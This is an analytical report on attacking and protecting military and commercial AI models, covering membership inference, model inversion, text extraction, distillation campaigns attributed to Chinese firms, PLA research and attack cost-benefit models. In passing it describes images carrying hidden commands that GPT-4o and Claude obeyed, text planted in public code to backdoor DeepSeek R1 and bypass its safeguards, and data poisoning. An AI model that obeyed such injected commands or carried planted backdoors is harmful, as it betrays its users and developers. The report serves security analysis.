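Stealing the weights adds little to membership inference. Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier findings that a model's error on an image is the best single clue to whether the image was in its training data, and an attacker can often calculate that error from the model's answers. A stolen copy does let the attacker query the model without the owner limiting or noticing the queries.

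Several studies have tested models closer to those used for targeting. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models* (2020) showed that the attack works on detectors without access to their internals. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022) found that models that label every pixel can leak considerably more than classifiers. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) applies the method to remote sensing images.

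Language models seem harder to test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA at a realistic scale. They measured the chance that the attack would score a random member above a random non-member. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the attack stayed below 70 percent in typical training conditions.

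The attack worked better when the model had been trained repeatedly on the same data. Hayes and colleagues found that the attack's score rose from 62 percent for a small model trained once on a full data set to 74 percent when the model was trained twice on half the data. Developers of image models usually train on the same data many times, and a military collection may be small, so a targeting model could leak more about its training data than a large language model.

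Membership inference has a serious practical limitation, because the attacker must already have the exact image it wants to check for in the training data. A state can photograph its own launcher, but it doesn't have the pictures an enemy drone took of it. The method is therefore best suited to images both sides could have, such as commercial satellite pictures, public data sets, or files a spy has already stolen.

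### Reconstructing images and text

Model inversion doesn't require the original image. Recent methods no longer adjust the picture directly. They use a second model, G, trained on public pictures, which turns a list of numbers w into a realistic image. The attacker adjusts w to minimise

−log P(y | G(w)) + λR(w)

The first term falls as the target model becomes more confident that the image shows y, such as a certain launcher. The second term penalises unrealistic images, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

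Recent studies have reported reconstruction success rates above 90 percent, but many of these successes were false positives. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private data, also recognises it. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested such classifiers on reconstructed faces that did not resemble the intended person. The classifiers accepted between 74 and 98 percent of these faces, but fewer than 1 percent of unrelated real faces. The reconstructions had become adversarial examples that fooled the second classifier as well as the first. Ho and colleagues found high false-positive rates in all 27 attack set-ups they examined.

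This hinders espionage but could help deception. A picture that looks nothing like a launcher but makes several models detect one could serve as a pattern for a decoy.

Even a genuine reconstruction usually shows the general appearance of a category rather than a particular photograph. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* that many individual training images resisted even the most advanced attacks. An intelligence service might recover the rough shape of a vehicle but not the road behind it or the date of the picture. It would also have to determine whether a convincing detail came from the enemy's data or from the public pictures used to train the generator G.

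Language models can sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. An attacker typically extracts it by supplying the beginning of a passage and letting the model continue. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting nearly complete copies of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. In most cases, though, the output matched at least part of the first chapter and then often diverged from the book.

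Famous books are an easy case for extraction because a model may see many copies and quotations of them during training, whereas a classified report might appear only once. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), language models "do not memorize all of their training data", but they do memorise some.

Matching text isn't always proof of memorisation either. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes cases in which models reproduced text from outside their training data about as often as text from inside it, because they were copying words already in the prompt. It proposes measuring how likely a model is to produce similar text it never saw, and accepting as evidence of memorisation only results that clearly exceed this baseline. Military reports follow fixed formats, so a model could complete many of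 their sentences without having memorised any of them.

The researchers could compare the output with the published books, but a spy would not have the original. A model may invent a plausible unit, place and date, and the spy would need other intelligence to check them. Membership inference may not help, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well it worked on a text and how easily they could extract that text.

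### What an intelligence service could conclude

A simpler experiment may produce more useful intelligence than any of these attacks. A state with a stolen detector can run thousands of pictures of its own equipment through it and count the errors. If the detector finds an old launcher in 90 percent of the pictures and a new one in 15 percent, the state has learned that the new launcher is harder for this model to find. It can repeat the experiment with pictures taken in snow, under netting or at dusk, and use the results to choose when and where to move.

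The model also gives clues about the owner's sensors. Its first layer shows how many channels each image has. Three usually means colour, while one suggests thermal, radar or black-and-white images. If the detector works well only when a truck is between 30 and 60 pixels long, its developers probably expected cameras within a certain range of heights or with certain lenses. The last layer shows how many categories the model can report, though their names may be in a separate file.

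Conclusions about what the owner has photographed are less certain. A detector may miss the new launcher because its developers had no pictures of it, or because they had pictures but trained the model badly. If a detector recognises an object, that doesn't prove the owner photographed it either, because developers can train on simulated images. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the Zaporizhzhia drone to Kramer as "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Such a drone could recognise a propane tank that Russia had never filmed.

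Locations are harder to infer than vehicles. If a detector is unusually confident about trucks in front of one particular hangar, its owner may have many images from that base, but other bases may have hangars of the same design. Terrain images stored on a captured drone are much better evidence because they directly show which ground the enemy has imaged.

### How much does theft improve an attack?

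Zhang and colleagues tested how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They repeated a one-step attack on a small image classifier with different amounts of information, using CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. In one version, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 73 to 8 percent. An attacker without the weights had to train a substitute model and rely on images that fooled the substitute also fooling the original.

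| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and the attacker's own images were blurred | 20% |

The attacker who knew nothing about the model still did 55 percentage points of damage, compared with 65 for the attacker who had full knowledge of it. Zhang and colleagues considered either attack sufficient to disrupt operations. An army that only wants to make a detector unreliable might therefore gain very little from a theft that takes years and risks exposing a spy.

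The gap looks larger to an army trying to hide. If the same figures applied to 100 vehicles, the enemy would correctly identify 18 without the theft and 8 if the army had stolen the model's weights, a cut of more than half. The army can also use the stolen weights to find out beforehand which vehicles are likely to be among the 8.

Knowing both the training data and the architecture provided most of the benefit, reducing accuracy to 10 percent even without the weights. Knowing only the architecture, which an attacker might identify from a captured computer's emissions, improved the attack by three points. The differences of one or two points may be due to chance, because training the same network twice rarely gives exactly the same result.

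Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may vary from case to case, and the gap would probably be different for military systems. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the attack changed them digitally. Any wrong answer counted as a success, whereas stolen weights help most when the attacker wants to cause a specific error. A thief would also normally replace the one-step method with a stronger attack, which could push the model's accuracy close to zero.

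The attacker's data were probably also unrealistically good. Blurring them was a mild way to simulate a different sensor, and it lowered the attacker's result by only two points. An army that had ordinary photographs and faced a thermal detector would be much worse off, so stealing the model probably matters more against an unfamiliar sensor than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. It probably matters less for crude concealment, because paint and printed patterns lose much of their precision outdoors, and with it some of the advantage of exact knowledge of the model.

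### Protecting a model

The defences against querying all make the model less useful to its owner. Lohn lists limits on the number of queries, deliberately less accurate answers, and classified servers that only cleared analysts can use. A query limit works well against an outsider who needs thousands of answers, but it does nothing once the outsider has a copy.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training image, even from the weights. During training, the developer caps each image's influence on the weights and adds random noise. In the simplest version, a number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and including an image can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. In the satellite example, a flag multiplied the odds of membership by 100, which raised the probability from 1 to 50 percent. With ε = 1, no test could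 raise it above about 2.7 percent.

The noise also makes the model less accurate and the training more expensive. Jebreel and Sánchez found that ordinary measures against overfitting, such as training on altered versions of each image, significantly weakened LiRA and improved accuracy. Starting from a model trained on a large public dataset helped further. These measures don't guarantee protection, but a military developer has good reason to use them for the accuracy alone.

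Differential privacy has a more basic weakness for armed forces, because, as Lohn points out, it does not hide traits that many training examples share. It could conceal whether the owner had a particular photograph of a launcher, but not that the model recognises launchers of that type. An enemy usually cares more about what the model recognises, and anyone with a copy can discover that by testing it.

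Zhang and colleagues considered keeping spare models. The owner divides the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and switches to another if a thief steals the one in use. This turns the thief's white-box attack into a black-box one. But each model is weaker because it learns from less data. With three models, accuracy under a black-box attack was only 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on everything. The defence did more harm than good unless theft was very likely.

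They also tried scrambling the pixels in a way the attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, whatever else the attacker knew, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent even without an attack. The scrambling method is also a secret to protect, and a captured drone would contain it.

Protecting the weights is hardest for weapons that operate without a link to a server. A model on a guarded server is hard to steal, but a drone that depends on the server needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A drone that carries its own model will sometimes crash intact. Its owner can encrypt the storage, leave out target categories the mission doesn't require, and load only the terrain images for the planned route. Encryption would probably have kept Ukraine's investigators from reading the terrain images and target list so easily, and extracting the full model from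 the chip's emissions would have been far harder.

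## Who is copying foreign AI models, and does it help their armed forces?

Chinese companies are the main known copiers. In 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government described large efforts to distil American language models, and most of the accusations were against Chinese commercial AI firms. Chinese military researchers have also published work that uses American models, but the known examples are fewer and fairly modest.

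| Activity | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Companies copying a rival's commercial model | Detailed accusations from several US companies and agencies |
| Armed forces using or distilling a commercial model | Published papers, mostly about research |
| Spies stealing a commercial developer's secrets | One conviction and several reported breaches |
| Spies copying an enemy's military model | Almost none, apart from captured equipment such as the drone computers in Zaporizhzhia |

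### What distillation transfers

Google researchers introduced the original form of distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition. It gives the new model, called the student, more than the final answers of the old one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher looks at a picture and gives "truck" a probability of 90 percent, "tractor" 9 percent and "tank" 1 percent. An ordinary label would tell the student only that the picture shows a truck. The probabilities also tell it that this truck looks more like a tractor than a tank. Training minimises

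−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for label i and qᵢ is the student's. The total is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Companies that sell access to language models usually return only text, so copiers collect that text and train their own models on it as they would on text written by experts. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described producing training data this way as one of the most common uses of distillation today. A copier can also use the original model, called the teacher, to grade answers from the new model, called the student. The student tries a problem several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

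Both methods transfer behaviour and skill, but neither gives the copier the teacher's weights or training data. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, stressed that distillation cannot "steal" a whole model. It lets the copier shorten or skip some stages of training, but the copier still has to build a capable base model first.

The quantities support her view. The largest set of campaigns with a published total involved 16 million exchanges. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the answers would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.3 percent of a five-trillion-token training set. That is far too little to replace general training, but a great deal for teaching specific skills near the end of training.

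Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. One probable reason is that a distilled model is trained only on answers to the questions the copier asks. If the copier collects millions of programming answers, the training data will contain no examples of the original model refusing to help with a biological weapon.

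For an army that wants to deceive enemy AI, a distilled chatbot is a poor substitute for a stolen targeting model. It contains no direct information about the detectors that search Maven's imagery. It might help the army design attacks on the language models that US analysts use, but anyone with an account can test those attacks on the commercial versions.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China accusing DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. According to Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. Neither report gives the number of prompts or user accounts involved, so it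 is hard to compare the scale of the alleged copying with what the other companies found.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The copiers apparently wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attacks to private companies and researchers around the world. During 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks, although those groups used Gemini for other purposes.

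Anthropic gave the most detailed figures on 23 February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
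| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

DeepSeek, the company OpenAI singled out, accounted for only about 1 percent of the total, but its requests were well chosen. In some, it asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is expensive to obtain in other ways. In others, it used Claude as a grader to train its own model.

The average account sent fewer than 700 requests, which a busy programmer could match. Anthropic says it found the campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It linked one campaign to Moonshot through request data that matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within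 24 hours.

This is strong evidence that the copying happened, though Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs. Its claims about the consequences deserve more caution because the company competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported export controls on advanced chips. It argued that, given the distillation, Chinese progress is weaker evidence that those controls have failed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

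### The US government and China's reply

In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. According to a Fudan University analysis, the State Department also told its missions around the world to draw attention to the problem. The analysis treats this as a way for Washington to extend its domestic policy abroad.

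According to a PC Gamer headline, China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander". The Chinese government has also accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argued that American firms do similar things. When the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, the company denied it and credited its own innovations.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, often through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also repeat the charge that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

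The agencies believe the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weaker than claiming that the government ordered them, and it does not show that the armed forces received the results.

The warning lists a dozen American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have given the wrong period or included later versions of V3. The error doesn't undermine the general finding, which matches what the companies reported, but it is a reason not to rely on individual entries.

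### How much did the Chinese companies gain?

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy. Toner thought in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She considered Chinese researchers innovative and pointed to other ways they acquire American ideas, both legal and illegal.

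The number of queries shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the copied answers. The companies could run this test but have little reason to publish the result.

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, gave the House committee a different argument. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, and he thinks copying would naturally produce such a steady gap, while independent innovation probably would not. But the gap could also be steady if Chinese developers read the same published research as American ones, hire from the same pool of experts, and always work with somewhat worse chips. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, which advocates a tougher policy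 towards China. He too concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to call itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. These answers are some evidence of copying, but people have posted a lot of chatbot output on the public web, so a model could pick up such statements there even if its developer never queried Claude or ChatGPT.

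### What Chinese military researchers did with American models

Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of American models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 1 August 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases linked to the military.

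In the clearest example, researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted a model to summarise code for military users, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used those summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* discusses what appears to be their paper, and reports that the Chinese model's summaries were about as accurate, complete and concise as GPT-3.5's. AsiaOne describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force.

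This shows how distillation can help an army that cannot use the original model. GPT-3.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, but an army can run the student model on its own computers, where OpenAI can't switch it off or see the data it processes. The gain is limited, though, because the student only had to match GPT-3.5 at one task, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared.

Cheung describes a similar project by Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. The researchers had an OpenAI model answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand before training on them. At the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that classifies social media posts. Such a program would be useful for censorship and surveillance, but less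 useful in battle.

The examples closest to combat may not involve American models. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and help choose targets without a radio link. China's Academy of Military Sciences did the same with a target-recognition model, which it ran on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. AsiaOne names no American model as the source for either project. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones, so these projects show that the PLA finds distillation useful, but they don't show that it copied anyone else's model.

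Another paper is directly relevant to deceiving enemy AI. In it, researchers from two PLA universities and an undisclosed unit distilled several models into a substitute and built tools to attack it. Cheung thinks the aim was to support further copying of closed models. The title he cites, *Black-box Attack Method Based on Improved Knowledge Distillation*, suggests the simpler aim of preparing black-box attacks on the originals. Cheung also reports that researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology hid written commands in images of tanks and warships, and that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude followed them.

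Cheung's evidence on concealment is weaker. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from detectors. According to its title, the paper is about backdoors in federated learning, a method in which several parties train a model together, and it seems to use distillation to hide the backdoor. Several of Cheung's other references appear to be swapped. For example, he cites a paper on classifying text for a claim about removing watermarks.

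Chinese journals take one to two years to publish such work, so the papers mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. The PLA may be doing much more now. Cheung reasonably treats the papers as evidence of the minimum the PLA can do, though a published experiment doesn't show that any unit adopted the result.

The armed forces may gain more indirectly. If distillation improves a Chinese company's general model and the PLA then uses that model, the PLA benefits without querying an American company's model itself. Cheung found that most of the distillation for public security used Chinese teacher models, some of which had probably learned from Western ones. How much of these models' ability came from the West is as uncertain in the PLA's case as in the companies'.

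An army can also avoid copying altogether by using a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Having the weights gives an army more than distillation would. Daily Maverick (2024), reporting on Chinese military use of Llama models, noted that Meta's terms forbid military use but that the company has few ways to enforce them.

### Espionage against the companies

A leading model's weights are the most valuable thing a spy could take from an AI company, but Toner estimates that the file is several terabytes. Copying three terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take almost seven hours, long enough for an alert company to notice.

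The proven thefts involve other secrets. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages, much of it about Google's AI chips and data centres. Mahmood says he intended the material for China's national AI programme. In 2023, an intruder read internal messages at OpenAI and learned how it develops its technology. In 2026, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Such data could help a copier more directly than millions of chatbot answers, because developers use it to train their own models.

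Mahmood also repeats a claim that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. The claim comes from a report that quotes unnamed people, and he gives no example of a stolen model. Even if proven, such a theft would be espionage against a company. It would matter more directly to the armed forces if the Pentagon also ran the stolen model on its classified networks.

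### Do the companies mislead copiers?

Google says it has "real-time proactive defenses that can degrade student model performance", but doesn't explain how they work. The description would fit showing only a summary of the model's reasoning, which gives a student model less to learn from, or giving slightly worse answers. Anthropic said in February that it was still developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without affecting legitimate customers. Neither company said in these reports that it gives suspected copiers false answers.

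The US government wants companies to go further. The September warning recommends that they "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make copying less useful. In April, Kratsios wrote that those who build on distillation "should have little confidence" in the resulting models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That statement may deter copying even if companies alter nothing, because a PLA unit that trains on American models' answers can't be sure they are reliable.

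Altered answers carry a risk for ordinary customers. If 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to copiers, and its software flags 90 percent of them and 0.5 percent of the others, it will flag 900 copiers and almost 5,000 honest customers. About 85 percent of the people who receive altered answers will then have done nothing wrong. A company could accept this if it only hid some reasoning, but it could hardly do so if it inserted errors into medical advice or working code.

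Copiers can also check the answers they receive, and the three agencies report that Chinese companies use quality tests to detect countermeasures. If a developer altered 5 percent of its model's answers, a copier who checked 100 against known solutions would almost certainly find at least one altered answer. If the developer altered only one answer in 1,000, the same check would find none about 90 percent of the time, and a campaign as large as Moonshot's would still collect some 3,400 altered answers. That could be enough to do harm. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, although it only made the models produce gibberish.

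There is some evidence that planted text can reach a leading Chinese model. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who put manipulated text into public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek collected it while gathering training data for R1, and the researcher could then use the resulting backdoor to bypass the model's safeguards. This text came from the open web, but it would have a similar effect if it arrived through an American chatbot's answers.

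A watermark is a gentler alteration that helps prove copying without spoiling the answers. For example, a secret rule could divide the vocabulary into two halves and make the teacher choose words from the first half 60 percent of the time instead of 50. A student trained on its answers might do so 51 percent of the time. No reader would notice, but in 100,000 words chance would rarely move the share more than 0.3 percentage points from 50 percent, so a one-point rise would be strong evidence of copying. According to Cheung, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. Cheung also describes work by PLA-linked researchers on removing watermarks while keeping the skills the student has learned.

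### Countries other than China

OpenAI's memo also reported distillation from Russia, though Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* describes this as occasional compared with activity from China. Google's account suggests that companies in many countries also use distillation. Neither gives evidence that the copied skills reached the Russian armed forces, which can download Western and Chinese models anyway.

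There is no comparable public record of the United States covertly copying a foreign model. Its 2025 AI Action Plan openly provides for evaluating foreign AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. The United States also has less reason to distil Chinese language models, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. A Chinese targeting model would be worth stealing, since the PLA doesn't publish those, but an intelligence service that had one would try to keep the theft secret so that the PLA didn't replace the model.

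## When is an attack on enemy AI worth its cost to the attacker?

An attack on enemy AI is worth making if its expected gain exceeds its expected costs. Counting only the attacker's own gains and losses, the condition is

p × V > C + q × L + R

p is the chance that the attack works, and V is the value of success. C is the cost of getting access to the enemy's model or data and preparing the attack. An enemy that discovers the attack may also find the spy or the network intrusion behind it, so q is the chance of losing that source and L is what the source was worth. R is the expected cost of the enemy's response, such as retaliation in kind.

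Suppose a planner puts p at 0.3, V at 100, C at 10, q at 0.5 and L at 30. The expected gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and access and the risk to the source subtract 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if R is below 5. These numbers are illustrative, but a planner will rarely know p to within five percentage points. If p is actually 0.25, the expected gain falls to 25, and any response makes the attack a net loss.

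The terms also depend on each other. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a Georgetown University study of network security, argues that reliably deceiving a machine learning system requires knowing a specific flaw in it. To find one, attackers may have to break into the target network long before the attack, perhaps while the system is still in development. So a higher p usually comes with a higher C and a more valuable source to lose.

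A state should therefore consider how much the stolen knowledge adds. Suppose the state in the example could train a substitute model instead of using the spy, at a cost of 2, and succeed 20 percent of the time. It would gain 20 − 2 = 18 before the enemy's response, compared with 5 for the attack that uses the spy. The spy adds 10 to the expected benefit but 23 to the cost. In the image test by Zhang and colleagues, full knowledge of the target likewise added only ten percentage points of damage.

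### Can the attacker tell whether it worked?

An attacker can sometimes tell almost at once whether a deception has worked. Maurin learned in two minutes that his fake radio call had succeeded, because he was watching the trench through a drone's thermal camera. It is similarly clear that a decoy has worked when the enemy fires a missile at it.

Concealment is much harder to judge, because success means that nothing happens. Suppose an enemy normally destroys 10 percent of an army's launchers each week, and effective camouflage paint would cut this to 5 percent. The army paints 20 launchers and loses none in the first week. The chance of this is about 36 percent if the paint works and 12 percent if it does nothing. A commander who initially gave the paint a 50 percent chance of working should now give it about 75 percent, which is still too uncertain to be a good basis for moving launchers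 in daylight.

The condition above leaves out the losses that come from relying on an attack that fails. A commander who trusts paint that doesn't work may take risks that he would otherwise avoid. If D is the resulting loss, the right-hand side needs another term, (1 − p) × D. In the example, a D of 10 adds 7 to that side, which is more than the margin of 5. An enemy that has discovered the trick could increase the loss by pretending to be fooled and following the painted vehicles to their base.

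Testing beforehand makes p less uncertain but raises C. Lohn notes that attackers who want to poison data often need a lot of time to train their own model and confirm that the poison works as intended. Even then, they haven't tested it on the enemy's model.

### How soon does retraining end the effect?

V depends heavily on how long the attack keeps working. Zhang and colleagues divide the defender's reaction into stages. The time needed to notice an attack varies greatly with luck, how often people check the results and whether statistical alarms are in place. Developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. New software can then reach the force within hours, while training people to work differently takes weeks.

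If a working attack is worth v a day, and the enemy takes d days to notice it and r days to fix the model, then

V = v × (d + r)

With v = 0.5, d = 20 and r = 180, V is 100, as in the example. An r of 180 days used to be realistic. The US Navy needed about six months to update the models its underwater drones use to recognise targets. In an exercise in autumn 2023, it cut this to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. If r falls to 5 days, V drops to 12.5 and p × V to less than 4, which doesn't cover the cost of access.

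Slow detection can make up for fast retraining, however. If the enemy takes 195 days to notice the attack and 5 to fix the model, V is 100 again. This favours concealment over decoys. Zhang and colleagues point out that defenders struggle to notice false negatives, while a wave of false positives gives them examples to train on immediately. The attacker must therefore choose between an effect it can observe, which the enemy will probably observe too, and one that lasts longer but is hard to confirm.

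RAND and Lohn seem to disagree about whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage once an attack is detected. In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues call it "often trivial" to update a model against a specific attack, and conclude that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it. Their radar detector recovered almost completely after retraining. Lohn, who was also on the RAND team, had written two years earlier that retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack. He compared the flaws in such models to hardware faults, which are hard to fix.

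An army can expect any particular trick for deceiving enemy AI to stop working quickly, but it can also expect to find another, because the general weakness remains. CSET reports that models adapted to resist one form of deception have proved vulnerable to another, and that nobody has found a defence against all of them.

Whether to keep attacking then depends on the cost of the next attack. If the first costs 10 because it requires a stolen model, but each variation costs 1, the attacker may profit from a long series of short-lived attacks. Physical attacks are often expensive to renew. Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the enemy could detect each version within a few days.

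An attack timed to support a single operation can be worthwhile even against an enemy that adapts very quickly, because it only has to work until the operation is over. For example, if a trick hides a missile battery until it has fired, the enemy can retrain its detector the next morning but cannot undo the damage.

### The electronic warfare comparison

Zhang and colleagues compare this contest to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept inventing radio and radar devices and ways to defeat them. They conclude that both sides should expect frequent failures, and that the side that reacts faster gains the advantage. To react, an armed force has to recognise that the enemy has defeated a device, withdraw it, and field a replacement.

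The faster a defender responds to a trick, the less the attacker gains from it. Suppose an attacker introduces a new trick every 30 days, and each works until the defender has noticed it and retrained. A defender that needs 30 days is always exposed, while one that needs 6 days is exposed 20 percent of the time, so the attacker gets a fifth of the benefit for the same effort. To restore the full effect, the attacker would have to invent and deploy a new trick every 6 days.

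*From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes a similar pattern in the drone war in Ukraine, where neither side's lead lasted long. Russia jammed the radio links between Ukrainian drones and their pilots. In 2024 Ukraine responded with drones whose software locks onto the target's image and completes the attack without a link. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect.

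Ukraine has organised its AI development around this kind of speed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukraine's defence industry trains small models on small data sets and can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. DroneXL (2026) reports that defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has also let companies train models on the ministry's battlefield data because "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle". An attacker facing Ukraine should assume a small r.

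The comparison with radar is weakest at the first step, recognising the failure. A radar operator can usually see that noise has filled the screen, but nothing similar shows that an AI system has missed a truck. For AI, regular checks by people may therefore help more than faster retraining.

### Would something cheaper do the job?

Even an attack that satisfies the condition is a bad choice if an ordinary method would achieve more for the same cost. Zhang and colleagues tested this with software that identifies speakers from intercepted speech. Using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, they compared three crude changes with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds carefully computed, almost inaudible noise. That attack can make transcription software turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward" while a listener hears the original words.

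| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second, did by far the most damage. A 10 percent cut reduced accuracy significantly, and people could not hear the difference. The computed attack required full knowledge of the target model and stopped working when the team sent the sound over a radio.

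The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Carlini-Wagner attack, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software and the team tested it on speaker identification. In a statistical analysis of the recordings, the three crude changes stood out clearly, while the computed attack was much harder to tell from normal speech. A defender could also counter the most effective crude change by training on several sampling rates. The crude methods therefore have a high p and a low C but probably won't work for long, and a computed attack makes more sense where the enemy must not notice.

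The same reasoning applies to vehicles. Smoke hides a truck from both human pilots and software, and its user doesn't need to know anything about either, but it lasts only minutes and reveals that something is there. Against radar, Zhang and colleagues suggest that transmitters could insert false information that deceives both people and AI, so using a signal that fools only the AI would make no sense. But the attacker must track the radar very accurately.

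Jamming, once the obvious cheap defense against drones, does little against one that no longer needs its radio link. As more drones finish their attacks on their own, fooling the software that guides them becomes more valuable, because jamming was one of the main alternatives.

### Use the flaw now or save it for war?

An attacker that has already found a flaw should ignore C, because it has spent that money whether or not it attacks. In the original example, using the flaw is then worthwhile if R is below 15, rather than only if R is below 5. But the attacker may not be able to use the flaw again.

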